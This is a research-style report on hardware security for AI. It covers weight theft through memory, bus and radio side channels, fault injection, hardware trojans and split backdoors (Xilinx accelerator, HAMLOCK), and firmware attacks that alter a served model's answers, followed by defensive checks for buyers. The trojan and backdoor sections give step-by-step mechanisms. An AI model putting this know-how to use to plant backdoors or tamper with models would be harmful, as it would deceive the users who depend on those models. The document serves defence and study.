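# Hardware and side-channel risks in AI systems

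## How AI hardware leaks or fails, and who can reach it

An AI model in use consists of a large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with input from a user or sensor. The program runs on physical chips that several companies helped make and ship, and other people may be able to open the case around them. A running chip also draws current, emits radio waves and takes a measurable time for each step. Hardware security for AI is the study of what an attacker can learn or change through these routes, even when the software has no flaws.

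*Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review by Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), describes what is at stake in the usual terms of computer security. Confidentiality covers the user's data and the developer's model, integrity covers the correctness of the model's answers, and availability covers whether it answers at all, which matters a good deal in a self-driving car. The review also explains that many hardware weaknesses persist because they come from the nature of circuits, such as current that varies with the data or memory cells that disturb their neighbours, and engineers cannot remove them the way programmers fix a bug. Much of the defence therefore consists of keeping particular attackers away from particular parts of the machine.

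### One inference, stage by stage

Inference is running a trained model on new input. When a phone runs a language model without a server, the weights are stored in flash, which has plenty of space but is slow to read. *Lever* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running language models on smartphones, puts typical flash bandwidth at 5 GB per second and a phone's working memory (DRAM) at around 10 GB, which the model has to share with the operating system and other apps. On a OnePlus 12, fetching a model of eight billion weights from flash took 991 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word), while the arithmetic took 93. If the weights fit in DRAM, it is therefore faster to copy them there once and keep them there.

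Quantisation helps models fit in memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, often 4 to 8 instead of 16, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with eight billion weights needs about 4 GB, a quarter of what it needs at 16.

The weights are the secret at this stage, since anyone who copies them out of flash or DRAM has the model. DRAM keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off. Lee and colleagues describe a "cold-boot" attack on a commercial edge accelerator (a chip built to speed up a model's arithmetic) in which researchers rebuilt a working model from what remained in the host computer's memory. An attacker can also alter weights in DRAM, for instance with Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly activating neighbouring rows of memory.

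The weights travel from DRAM to the processor that does the multiplying. On a phone, the general processor, the graphics processor (GPU) and the neural processing unit usually share one memory. A server's GPU is normally on its own card, connected through a link called PCIe, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack that extracted entire models from unencrypted PCIe traffic. Even when the contents are encrypted, the addresses and timing of memory requests still reveal where one layer of the model ends and the next begins. Lee and colleagues cite work that reconstructed a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) from memory traffic patterns alone.

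The processor combines the user's input with the model's weights, and its radio emissions during this computation can leak information about the prompt and the reply. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered generated words and the rough meaning of prompts from recordings of these emissions. The language model had about one billion weights and ran on the general processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. It reads the whole prompt in one pass, then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the model's 16 layers produce a list of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state *h*. The processor then multiplies *h* by a large table of weights, *W*. The result, *z = Wh*, contains a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those scores.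 The radio emission from this multiplication varied with the values in it, which include traces of the prompt in *h* and the scores in *z* that largely determine the reply.

An attacker can also cause arithmetic errors. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, briefly disturbing the clock signal in 0.1% of cycles significantly degraded a model's accuracy.

The result then goes to a screen or a motor, or back across the internet if the model is hosted. Encryption hides the words of a hosted model's answer but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them.

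### Three kinds of weakness

Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, sort attacks on AI chips into hardware trojans, fault injection and side channels. Securing a whole device requires slightly broader categories that also cover counterfeit parts and stolen memory contents. These categories are hardware altered or misdescribed before delivery, hardware disturbed or opened in use, and information that leaks while the device works correctly.

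*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) describes where hardware problems can enter the supply chain before delivery. A hardware trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, is most plausibly added during design or manufacture. Firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip, is more plausibly altered during programming, repair or refurbishment, where legitimate reprogramming can hide the change. Counterfeit and relabelled chips may work well enough electrically even though they are not the parts the buyer ordered. Ordinary acceptance tests check that a part gives the right outputs, so they miss a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger, and the laboratory methods that would expose it take days to weeks per device.

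It is hard to judge from public cases how often any of this happens. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for brain-computer interfaces, recounts one widely reported episode in which intelligence agencies intercepted network equipment in transit, fitted monitoring hardware and resealed the boxes. It also mentions contested reports of spy chips on server motherboards. For AI in particular, *HAMLOCK* (2025) demonstrates an attack that splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The model passes software checks and misbehaves only on the altered hardware, so a clean model file is weak reassurance.

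Attackers can target an intact device in use by reading out its memory, tapping its connections, or injecting faults, which means deliberately disturbing the hardware so that it computes or stores a wrong value. AI models tolerate random errors quite well, but Lee and colleagues cite work in which 10 to 20 selected bit flips reduced a quantised model to random guessing. The attacker needed full knowledge of the model to select them. The damage also lasts, because a device that only runs inference normally reuses the same weights for every later request.

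A side channel is a measurable by-product of computation, such as time or power draw, that reveals something about the data. The attacker only observes, so the device behaves normally and may keep no sign of the attack. In correlation power analysis, for example, the attacker tests which guess at a secret value best predicts the measured power or radio signal. *BarraCUDA* (2023) used side-channel analysis to recover model weights from the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers for edge use.

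These methods were developed for attacking encryption chips, and AI chips are harder targets in several ways. A cipher key has 128 or 256 bits and the algorithm is public, while a model may have billions of weights in an unknown arrangement. AI chips also run many arithmetic units at once, which makes the signal harder to read. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today in April 2026, concludes that no existing side channel can recover the weights of a large language model scalably and predictably. This gives only limited protection, because an attacker seldom needs every weight. Knowing the architecture alone makes other attacks on a model more effective, and if a model classifies patients by disease, a single leaked label reveals private health information.

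### One round of federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on many separate devices. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the standard round. A server sends the current weights to a group of devices. Each device runs the model on some of its own data, measures the error and computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce that error. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, each device returns the gradient for one batch of data, and the server averages the gradients to update the model. In Federated Averaging, the usual baseline, each device takes several training steps locally and returns the resulting weights. The server averages these, often giving more influence to devices with more data, and sends out the new model in the next round.

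In federated learning, the raw data never leaves the device, but each device sends out a gradient computed from that data, and the gradient can contain enough detail to reconstruct some of it. Researchers call this gradient inversion. It does not rely on physical signals such as current or radio waves, and a flawless chip with encrypted memory would send the same gradient. This report groups it with hardware leakage partly because whoever secures a fleet of devices that train together has to guard against both. It also works much like a side channel, in that correct operation produces a by-product that depends on a secret, and someone in the right place can read it. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise describes the main concern as leakage that occurs even when every participant behaves correctly. It is still unclear how serious the threat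 is, and *SPEAR++* (2025) describes the conditions under which such attacks are realistic as poorly understood.

### Where an attacker can stand

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) classifies attackers by whether they only watch or also interfere, and by whether they reach the hardware physically or through software. Defenders will find it more useful to ask who the attackers are.

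A supplier is anyone who handles the hardware before its user does, from the designer of a circuit block to a repair shop. A supplier can insert a trojan that leaks data, falsifies results or drains a battery. This takes planning, because the supplier usually has to act before knowing exactly what the chip will run.

Anyone with physical access to a device, whether its owner, a thief, a technician or a data centre employee, can read storage, tap connections and induce faults. Physical attacks have even defeated trusted execution environments, the isolated areas meant to protect code and data from whoever runs the machine. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's environments, SecurityWeek reported. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its position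 that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Customers who rent such servers must therefore still trust the people who can open them.

An attacker with a probe needs less access, but often has to get within millimetres of the device. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model theft through physical side channels, gives the example of a hospital employee who fits a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. The survey's general assumptions favour the attacker, who also owns an identical device to practise on and faces no countermeasures. Alhalawani and colleagues put their probe against the underside of the circuit board, directly at the processor. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) achieved the longest range, recovering model architectures from GPU emissions up to 6 metres away and through walls. They did not recover weights. They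 tested five consumer GPUs, so the range may not carry over to a data centre full of racked accelerators.

Another user of the same chip can attack it without physical access. Cloud providers let customers take turns on one GPU, and *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that an ordinary GPU program could use Rowhammer to reach other users' GPU memory and then take over the whole machine. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) gained similar control even with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on, which Nvidia recommends as the defence. They tested workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory, also common in the cloud. The result does not show that accelerators with other types of memory have the same weakness.

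Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) found that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets could reveal to someone observing the traffic whether a conversation with a hosted chatbot concerned a chosen topic. It lists an internet provider, someone on the local network and someone on the same Wi-Fi router as possible observers. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had deployed protections by the time of publication.

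In federated learning, devices normally send model updates to a server. A passive server sends out the unaltered model and only inspects the updates it gets back. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) defines an active server as one that first changes the model's weights or biases so that the updates reveal more about the training data. Devices can sometimes detect that change, so an active attack is riskier for the server's operator.

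### Which positions are realistic where

For edge devices such as phones, cameras and drones, the main attackers to consider are the person holding the device and someone with a probe. These devices are out in public or in strangers' hands, often with little tamper resistance. An attack from another program on the same processor is possible on a phone but unlikely on a camera that runs a single application. A network observer learns little about a model that runs locally and sends no data.

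An embedded controller is a small chip, typically with its own memory, that runs a modest model inside a pump, motor or vehicle. It seldom has a second user. Suppliers and repair shops matter more, because replacement parts and firmware updates are routine in the field and, as Thummala and colleagues point out, their origin can be harder to establish than that of the original parts. A simple processor also does fewer things at once than a large accelerator, so its emissions are probably easier to interpret.

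A federated learning fleet has every weakness of its devices, plus those of the server. Because the server sends the current weights to each participant, the model is hardly a secret within the fleet, and the main concern becomes protecting the training data.

In a data centre, locks and guards make it unlikely that a stranger could attach a probe to the hardware. The realistic outside attackers are other customers on shared chips, network observers and suppliers, while staff have physical access. Many large accelerators keep their memory in the same package as the processor, which removes the exposed connection that an attacker could tap, but the server's main processor often still has separate memory and so keeps that connection.

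| Attacker position | What it can obtain | What it can alter | Where it is most realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Potentially any data the altered part handles | Firmware, model behaviour, availability | All four settings, especially embedded controllers and custom accelerators |
| Person holding the device | Weights and data from storage, memory and connections; some protected keys | Firmware, stored weights, single computations | Edge devices, embedded controllers, federated fleets; staff in a data centre |
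| Person nearby with a probe | Architecture; weights of some small models; generated words and the gist of prompts | Nothing, if only listening | Edge devices and embedded controllers |
| Other user of the same chip | Architecture; other users' GPU memory after a successful Rowhammer attack | Other users' weights and data, in the worst case the whole machine | Data centres with shared chips |
| Observer of network traffic | The likely topic of a conversation | Nothing, if only listening | Hosted models in data centres |
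| Passive federated server | Some training data, from the updates | Nothing beyond the agreed training | Federated fleets |
| Active federated server | More training data than a passive server | The model it sends to devices | Federated fleets, with some risk of detection |

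## Checking the origin of chips and the firmware they run

Hardware counts as unverified if the buyer cannot confirm that the parts match their labels, that circuit designs from outside firms do only what they should, that nobody added a hidden circuit, and that the firmware is what its maker released. The buyer can check labels and firmware by fairly ordinary means. Hidden circuits are much harder to find, and a buyer would probably miss a well-made one.

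### Relabelled parts and bought-in designs

Genuine chips can also be relabelled. In 2025, investigators in Texas broke up a suspected smuggling ring that allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with the name of an invented company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The chips were presumably genuine, but a buyer at the end of such a supply chain cannot know who has handled them.

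The information a chip reports about itself is also weak evidence. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher tampered with the power supply of an old Nvidia mining card, sold with 8 GB of memory, and made it behave like an 80 GB A100, a much more expensive data-centre chip. Data that the ransomware group INC Ransom claims to have stolen from Nvidia could also help people sell counterfeits, according to a researcher quoted in Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers*. The group claims to have taken about 650 GB of files, including parts lists and controller firmware, but Nvidia has not confirmed the theft.

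Most modern chips combine circuit designs from several companies. A firm that makes a camera chip may license the whole AI accelerator as a finished block, then send the combined design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within* that one rogue participant at any stage is often enough to insert a hidden circuit. The commercial accelerator they studied, from Xilinx, comes as an encrypted design file that an ordinary customer cannot read. But the encryption standard has known weaknesses, so a skilled attacker could decrypt the design, change it and encrypt it again.

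### A hardware trojan, step by step

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) gave an early demonstration of a hardware trojan in networks that read handwritten digits. Altering on average 0.03% of the neurons in one layer made the network put a chosen input in the class the attacker wanted. The trojan was part of a circuit built for one particular network, but a supplier usually does not know which model an accelerator will run. Warnecke and colleagues solved this problem with a trojan that stays empty until someone programs it after deployment. They built it into a Xilinx accelerator running on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and used it against a model that recognises traffic signs.

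The accelerator cannot hold a whole model, so it fetches weights from memory in small batches. The trojan is in the circuit that fetches them. It consists of a small store for replacement weights, a list of memory addresses, and a switch that selects either the genuine weights or the replacements. The store is empty when the chip leaves the factory, and the accelerator works normally with any model.

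Later, the attacker extracts the model from a device in use and computes a backdoored version, which makes a mistake only when a chosen pattern appears in the image. Because the trojan has little room, the researchers searched for a version that changed as few weights as possible. They used only 30 photographs of stop signs, which they took in their own city, and did not need the training data. The attacker then has to load the replacement weights into the chip, perhaps through a software update or during a visit to a workshop. In the experiment, the team loaded them by updating the FPGA's configuration.

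From then on, the trojan checks the address of each fetch against its list and swaps in a replacement when they match, so the rest of the accelerator computes with altered weights. The system still recognises ordinary stop signs, but it usually reports a right-of-way sign when a stop sign carries the attacker's square pattern, which covered 6.25% of the image in this test.

With 30 weights replaced, the pattern worked 78% of the time. Replacing more weights raised the rate to at most 83%. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model after quantisation. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

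Checking the model file cannot reveal this attack, because the weights change only inside the accelerator, after the checks. The file itself is unmodified, so its checksum is correct and a scanner has no backdoor to find.

*HAMLOCK*, the split backdoor from the previous section, does change the file, but only the weights of up to three neurons. These neurons produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. One added circuit detects those values, and another forces the wrong answer. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports that the altered model misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered images in software alone, while the simplest version of the attack misclassified all of them on the altered chip.

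Both attacks are hard to carry out. The one by Warnecke and colleagues requires someone to tamper with the design and someone, possibly a different person, to reach the device afterwards, which they consider feasible for states and multinational companies. HAMLOCK requires a manufacturer who knows the model. Its size and power figures are estimates from chip-design software because the team did not manufacture a chip. The researchers also acknowledge that incidents involving AI accelerators in real use have not been widespread. Most buyers of cameras or motor controllers are probably more likely to encounter a counterfeit part or altered firmware than either attack.

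### What each detection method misses

The most direct way to find a hidden circuit is to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit from the pictures. This destroys the chip, so the result applies only to the chip examined. The analyst also has to recognise a small malicious addition in an unfamiliar design. Warnecke and colleagues consider the whole process infeasible in practice, and note that even a state with the means could not do it for many chips.

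Logic testing, which checks a chip's outputs for many inputs, is much cheaper but tends to miss rare triggers. A test before delivery cannot detect the programmable trojan, because no trigger exists until the attacker loads the replacement weights.

Comparing a chip's power draw or timing with a trusted sample can reveal a trojan even if its trigger is unknown, because an inactive trojan still takes up space and usually draws some current. But untampered chips from the same production line also differ slightly. HAMLOCK's reported extra power and area are as low as 0.01%, which would be too small to distinguish from that variation. One version on one accelerator design used a few percent more power, according to Help Net Security, and might be easier to spot. A timing comparison would miss the Xilinx trojan because it adds no clock cycles. If the designer or the supplier of the block inserted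 the trojan, every chip has it, so there is no trusted sample to compare with.

These objections are plausible, but little evidence supports them. The HAMLOCK team did not run hardware tests against its own trojan because it judged them impractical, so the claim that the trojan is undetectable is an untested prediction.

A buyer who has the model can also run it in ordinary software and compare its answers with the chip's. The comparison needs many inputs, and a difference in the final answer may appear only if one of them contains the trigger. Comparing the model's raw scores might reveal the Xilinx trojan sooner, because its replacement weights are present for every image. It would not help against HAMLOCK, which does not change the scores until the trigger appears.

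The remaining option is to monitor the device in use. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security that tracking a model's internal behaviour while it runs can be very effective. Warnecke and colleagues are less keen because monitoring neurons takes extra computation, which defeats the purpose of an accelerator. For small devices, Rahaman and colleagues favour performance counters, which record how a workload runs with little overhead. Counters probably record too little detail to catch a trojan that changes one answer in a million.

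### Firmware outside the operating system

An AI server contains smaller computers besides its main processor. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets operators restart the machine, open a console and install firmware remotely. A data processing unit (DPU) takes over networking, encryption and security work from the main processor. Each runs its own firmware, which the server's security software normally cannot inspect.

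Researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 management controllers reachable from the public internet, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Of these, 24,650 gave out a code derived from the password before login, and an attacker can test guesses against that code on their own computers. The researchers judged that about a third of the passwords could be recovered using public word lists or predictable factory formats. Supermicro, whose servers are common in AI data centres, ships each machine with a unique password of ten capital letters, and eight GPUs could try every combination in about an hour.

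In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in management controllers. With these vulnerabilities, he estimates in Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, an attacker can enter one in three controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, up from about 12%. Criminals already exploit flaws of this kind. Cybersecurity News (2026) notes that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a login bypass in widely used controller firmware to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, reportedly the first such entry for a management controller.

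In October 2026 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, showed how an attacker could use this kind of access to change a language model's answers. According to a CNN report on Scripps News, the attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the server's DPU or management controller, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change the server's memory without going through the operating system. Eclypsium's researchers used this to alter the model's weights on an Nvidia platform, in an attack that took less than a minute.

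After one such change, the model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Such attacks can therefore produce fluent wrong answers, which are harder to notice than the random guessing that many bit-flip attacks cause. Two selected examples are not enough to establish how precisely an attacker could steer a model in general.

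Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration (Eclypsium, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026), but an Nvidia spokesperson played down the results. The spokesperson said that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. These protections limit which parts of memory each attached device may read or write, so a compromised DPU could not reach the weights.

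Nvidia's point about the protections is fair, and Eclypsium had itself said that some settings must be off. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, also called the attack fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. The two companies differ mainly in emphasis, with Eclypsium saying that protection depends on how operators configure and use the controls. Neither company said how many AI servers run with the controls switched off. Even a setting that appears to be on may not be. HelixCipher, in *Security Starts Earlier Than Some Might Think*, describes motherboards from four manufacturers that could report the protection as active during start-up when it was not.

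The DPU also matters because Nvidia is giving it more responsibility. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* describes Sentry, a system that monitors AI agents from a separate BlueField-4 DPU and should keep working even if an attacker takes over the main server. The separation is sensible as long as the DPU itself is secure, but Eclypsium's researchers Lyakhov and Michael had already bypassed secure boot on the older BlueField-3 and used the DPU to attack the server's memory, as described in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*.

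### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Suspicion of hidden functions has also affected the chip trade. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over documents.

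Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). The following week, the company also denied building in "kill switches". According to CPO Magazine, Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, as a warning against the idea.

The public evidence for a backdoor is weak. The regulator did not name its experts, and its statement identified no circuit, firmware or incident. The worry about tracking had a firmer basis. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips for export to include location verification (Ticong, 2025, *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks*). Representative Bill Foster, who supported the proposal, had said that many chips, including Nvidia's, already contained the necessary technology (dientuungdung.vn,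 *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*). But a chip that can help confirm its location does not necessarily have a remote off switch. Nvidia's denial is also hard to verify, because hidden circuits are hard to rule out.

The dispute seems to have faded without a published finding either way, and attention has moved to a newer chip. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China in December 2025, and the US later approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Actual H200 sales remain small, partly because Beijing has been slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The Korea Times reported in December 2026 that Nvidia has said it will require some AI data centres outside the US to use a tracking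 tool. Nvidia has announced this tool openly, unlike a secret backdoor, but that will probably do little to reassure a government that already objected to tracking.

### What a buyer can check, and in what order

The first step is an inventory, which should list the maker, part number and serial number of each chip and board, and the version of every piece of firmware. On a server, that includes the management controller, DPU and network cards. On a camera or motor controller, it covers only the processor, any separate accelerator, the memory, the storage and the radio. Eclypsium and other companies sell tools that compile such inventories, but a spreadsheet is enough for a small device.

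The buyer can then ask suppliers for evidence about the parts on the list. For a finished product, this means a purchase record that traces back to the manufacturer, with serial numbers the manufacturer recognises. Some hardware can also sign a statement of its own identity (attestation). For a custom chip, the buyer should find out who supplied each design block and which foundry made the chip. Outsiders can check an open design for trojans, though Warnecke and colleagues warn that a factory could still build something else. Laboratory inspection is too expensive to use on every part, so it is best reserved for those with gaps in their history.

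A buyer can check firmware fairly conclusively by copying what is installed and comparing it with the image the maker published for that exact version. Ideally the copy comes straight from the storage chip, because altered firmware could respond to a request with a clean copy of itself. Relying on the device's own signature check instead is risky. *Signed and Dangerous* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes how researchers again broke the firmware validation on Supermicro's management controllers after the company had fixed an earlier flaw. Comparison won't reveal tampering that happened before the maker published the firmware, because both copies will contain the same changes.

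After that, the management controllers and DPUs need their own network, which only administrators can reach. The buyer should replace factory passwords, install updates and confirm that memory access protections are working. These arrangements can fail silently, so one check is not enough. Moore explains that on many servers, the main system and the management controller share one network socket. After a reset, the controller can pick up an address on whichever network is plugged in. Regular scans will find controllers that have ended up on the wrong network. Most edge devices have no management controller, so the equivalent step is to restrict who can install updates or connect service equipment.

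None of this proves that the silicon matches its design, but the last step does make some trojans harder to use. The one in the Xilinx accelerator is harmless until somebody programs it, and a secure update route and a trustworthy workshop may prevent that. HAMLOCK requires altered weights as well as an altered chip. A buyer who trains a model and loads it without the manufacturer's help could therefore prevent the signal that activates the trojan, unless the manufacturer's conversion software changes the weights before they reach the chip. A trojan that requires neither later programming nor altered weights, such as one that drains the battery after a set number of inferences, could pass every check in this procedure.

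## Closing debug ports, boot modes and model storage on a device

Even when a board has genuine parts and unaltered firmware, anyone who opens the case can sometimes copy its model. Engineers use debug connections to load software onto an empty board, watch it start and diagnose crashes, and these connections often stay in place when the product ships. Security inspectors look for them early. According to Synacktiv's *How to voltage fault injection*, the ideal result of such an inspection is a copy of the device's whole file system, which helps the inspector find a way to take control. If the device runs a model locally, the copy will usually include it.

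### The interfaces an inspector meets

| Interface | Purpose | What it exposes if left open | How to close it | Cost in repair and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug port (JTAG) | Halting and examining the processor during development | Everything in memory, including decrypted weights, which an attacker can also change | Disable it with a fuse, or require a signed unlock | The maker loses a way to examine failed units, or has to guard an unlock key |
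| Serial console (UART) | Start-up messages and a command line for developers | The messages, and sometimes a command line with full rights | Turn off the input or the whole console in production software | Technicians lose the messages that explain a failed start |
| USB recovery mode | Loading software when storage is empty or damaged | A way to run other software before the normal system starts | Accept only signed software, or disable the mode for good | Only the key holder can revive a dead board, or nobody can |
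| External flash chip | Storing firmware and the model | All its contents, to anyone with a chip reader | Encrypt and sign the contents | Repair shops can't move the chip to another board or recover its data |
| Removable storage | Easy updates and replacement | All its contents, without any tools | Encrypt the card, and start only from soldered storage | Technicians can't fix a device by swapping the card |
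| Expansion bus (PCIe) | Adding accelerators, drives and network cards | System memory, which many cards can read directly | Switch off unused slots and limit each card's memory access | Replacement cards may need new settings |

A debug port gives the most complete access. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used the debugger on a development board to halt a small Arm processor at chosen points and read or write any register or memory address. They did this only to check their experiment, but an attacker with the same access to a finished product could copy the weights. Makers usually close the port by blowing a fuse, a bit on the chip that can be written only once.

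A serial console is easy to overlook because it may be just a few unmarked metal pads. Leaving off the connector does little to protect it, since anyone can solder wires to the pads. Some makers disable the console's input but keep its output so that a technician can see where start-up failed, though the start-up messages can also help someone time an attack.

The usual defence on an expansion bus is the IOMMU, which enforces the memory access limits described earlier. However, it depends on sound software. GPUBreach got past an active IOMMU through a flaw in the GPU drivers, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. An IOMMU also does not protect against a probe on the memory connection.

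Locking a device can make it harder to repair, most clearly when the lock covers recovery mode. Recovery mode on Nvidia's Shield TV, a streaming box, accepts only messages signed with the manufacturer's key, so officially only Nvidia can revive a unit whose start-up software is damaged. Lu (2022), in *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, describes repairing one anyway by exploiting a security flaw in the chip. Locks can also hinder investigators. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the abstract of a hacker conference talk on Tesla's Autopilot computer, notes that the hardware protecting Tesla's models also blocks access to camera recordings that could help explain crashes.

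### Secure boot, from the chip to the model file

Secure boot determines which software a device will run. It begins with the boot ROM, permanent start-up code built into the chip at the factory. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe in *Glitching AP4* how this works on Tesla's Autopilot computer. The chip holds a hash (a short fingerprint) of Tesla's root certificate. At power-on, the boot ROM loads the certificate from flash and compares its hash with the stored one. If they match, the boot ROM uses the certificate to check a series of signatures, ending with that of the first bootloader, the program that starts the next stage. Each stage then checks the next, up to the Linux system.

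To protect a model, the chain must also check the model file, a step that is easy to leave out. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models Apple builds into its operating systems, for example to sort text messages and predict battery charging. Apple's devices verify the system volume at start-up and then keep it read-only, but the researchers did not see a model's weights being checked again when software loaded them.

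Researchers removed the protections on a virtual iPhone and changed 16 bytes in a small model that chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent ones. The answer flipped for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. A restart restored the original answers. Apple's arrangement therefore works as long as the start-up checks do, because changing these models requires a jailbreak or control of the boot process. A device with a signed Linux system that keeps its models in an ordinary writable folder is less secure, because anyone who gains write access can replace the model and the change survives a restart.

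Keys shared across a product line are another weak point. To check signatures, each device needs only the maker's public key, which an attacker can't use to sign software. The private key stays with the maker, but if it leaks, an attacker can sign software for every device that accepts its signatures. Encryption is riskier because each device has to hold a decryption key. If all devices hold the same one, an attacker who extracts it from one device can read the model from any of them. Separate keys limit the damage, but the maker then has to prepare keys or updates for each device.

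Flaws in the boot ROM are the hardest to repair. The best-known case, from 2018, involves Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. Tegra chips also run the Jetson TX1 and TX2, boards that Naked Security describes as designed for embedded deep learning and computer vision. The X1's USB recovery mode should have accepted only signed software, but incoming data could overflow the space reserved for it and overwrite neighbouring memory, which let an attacker run any code. Temkin reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the flaw broke the whole chain of checks and exposed secrets stored in fuses.

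An attacker needs physical access to the USB connection, according to NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw. That requirement gives little protection to a robot or camera in a public place. Nvidia could correct the code in the factory, but not in chips that had already left it, according to Temkin (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2018). Cisco (2018), which used the chip in some products, released updates that permanently disable recovery mode. Presumably nobody can then use that mode to restore a unit that won't start.

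### Encrypted models and the keys that open them

Encrypting the model file protects the model on a copied flash chip only if the attacker can't also get the key. The device has to decrypt the model before running it, normally with nobody there to type in a password, so the key must be somewhere the device can reach. If the key is inside the app or in another file on the same board, the attacker can copy both. Even if the key is well hidden, the attacker may be able to read the decrypted weights from ordinary memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which describes a system for running language models in an isolated part of an Arm processor, notes that attackers can extract the weights from memory in apps that encrypt only the file.

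In the newest count of unprotected models, Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 of Apple's own model files from Apple devices and system images, and found readable weights in 368 of them, about a third. The remaining files are not necessarily encrypted, because the team recognised no encryption in any of the storage formats and its scan could not interpret some of the files. The total includes copies of the same model on different platforms.

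Models in other companies' apps have often been extractable too. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites an analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps that yielded 16,500 models. Extraction from the app package worked for 48.81% of models. An older study by Sun and colleagues, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and that researchers could still extract models from 66% of those that did. Only about a fifth of the apps had protection that the researchers could not get past. These studies cover phones and other consumer devices, so the rates for cameras and motor controllers may be higher or lower.

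Hardware has better places to keep a key, and small processors often use fuses. IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) describes a Raspberry Pi microcontroller on which a short start-up program reads the key from the fuses, decrypts the rest of the firmware into the chip's own memory and runs it. An attacker with a copy of the external flash then has to extract the key from the fuses, and the difficulty depends on the type of fuse. According to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), anyone with an optical microscope can read laser-cut fuses, which are on the chip's top metal layer. Reading the antifuses it studies takes much more specialised equipment.

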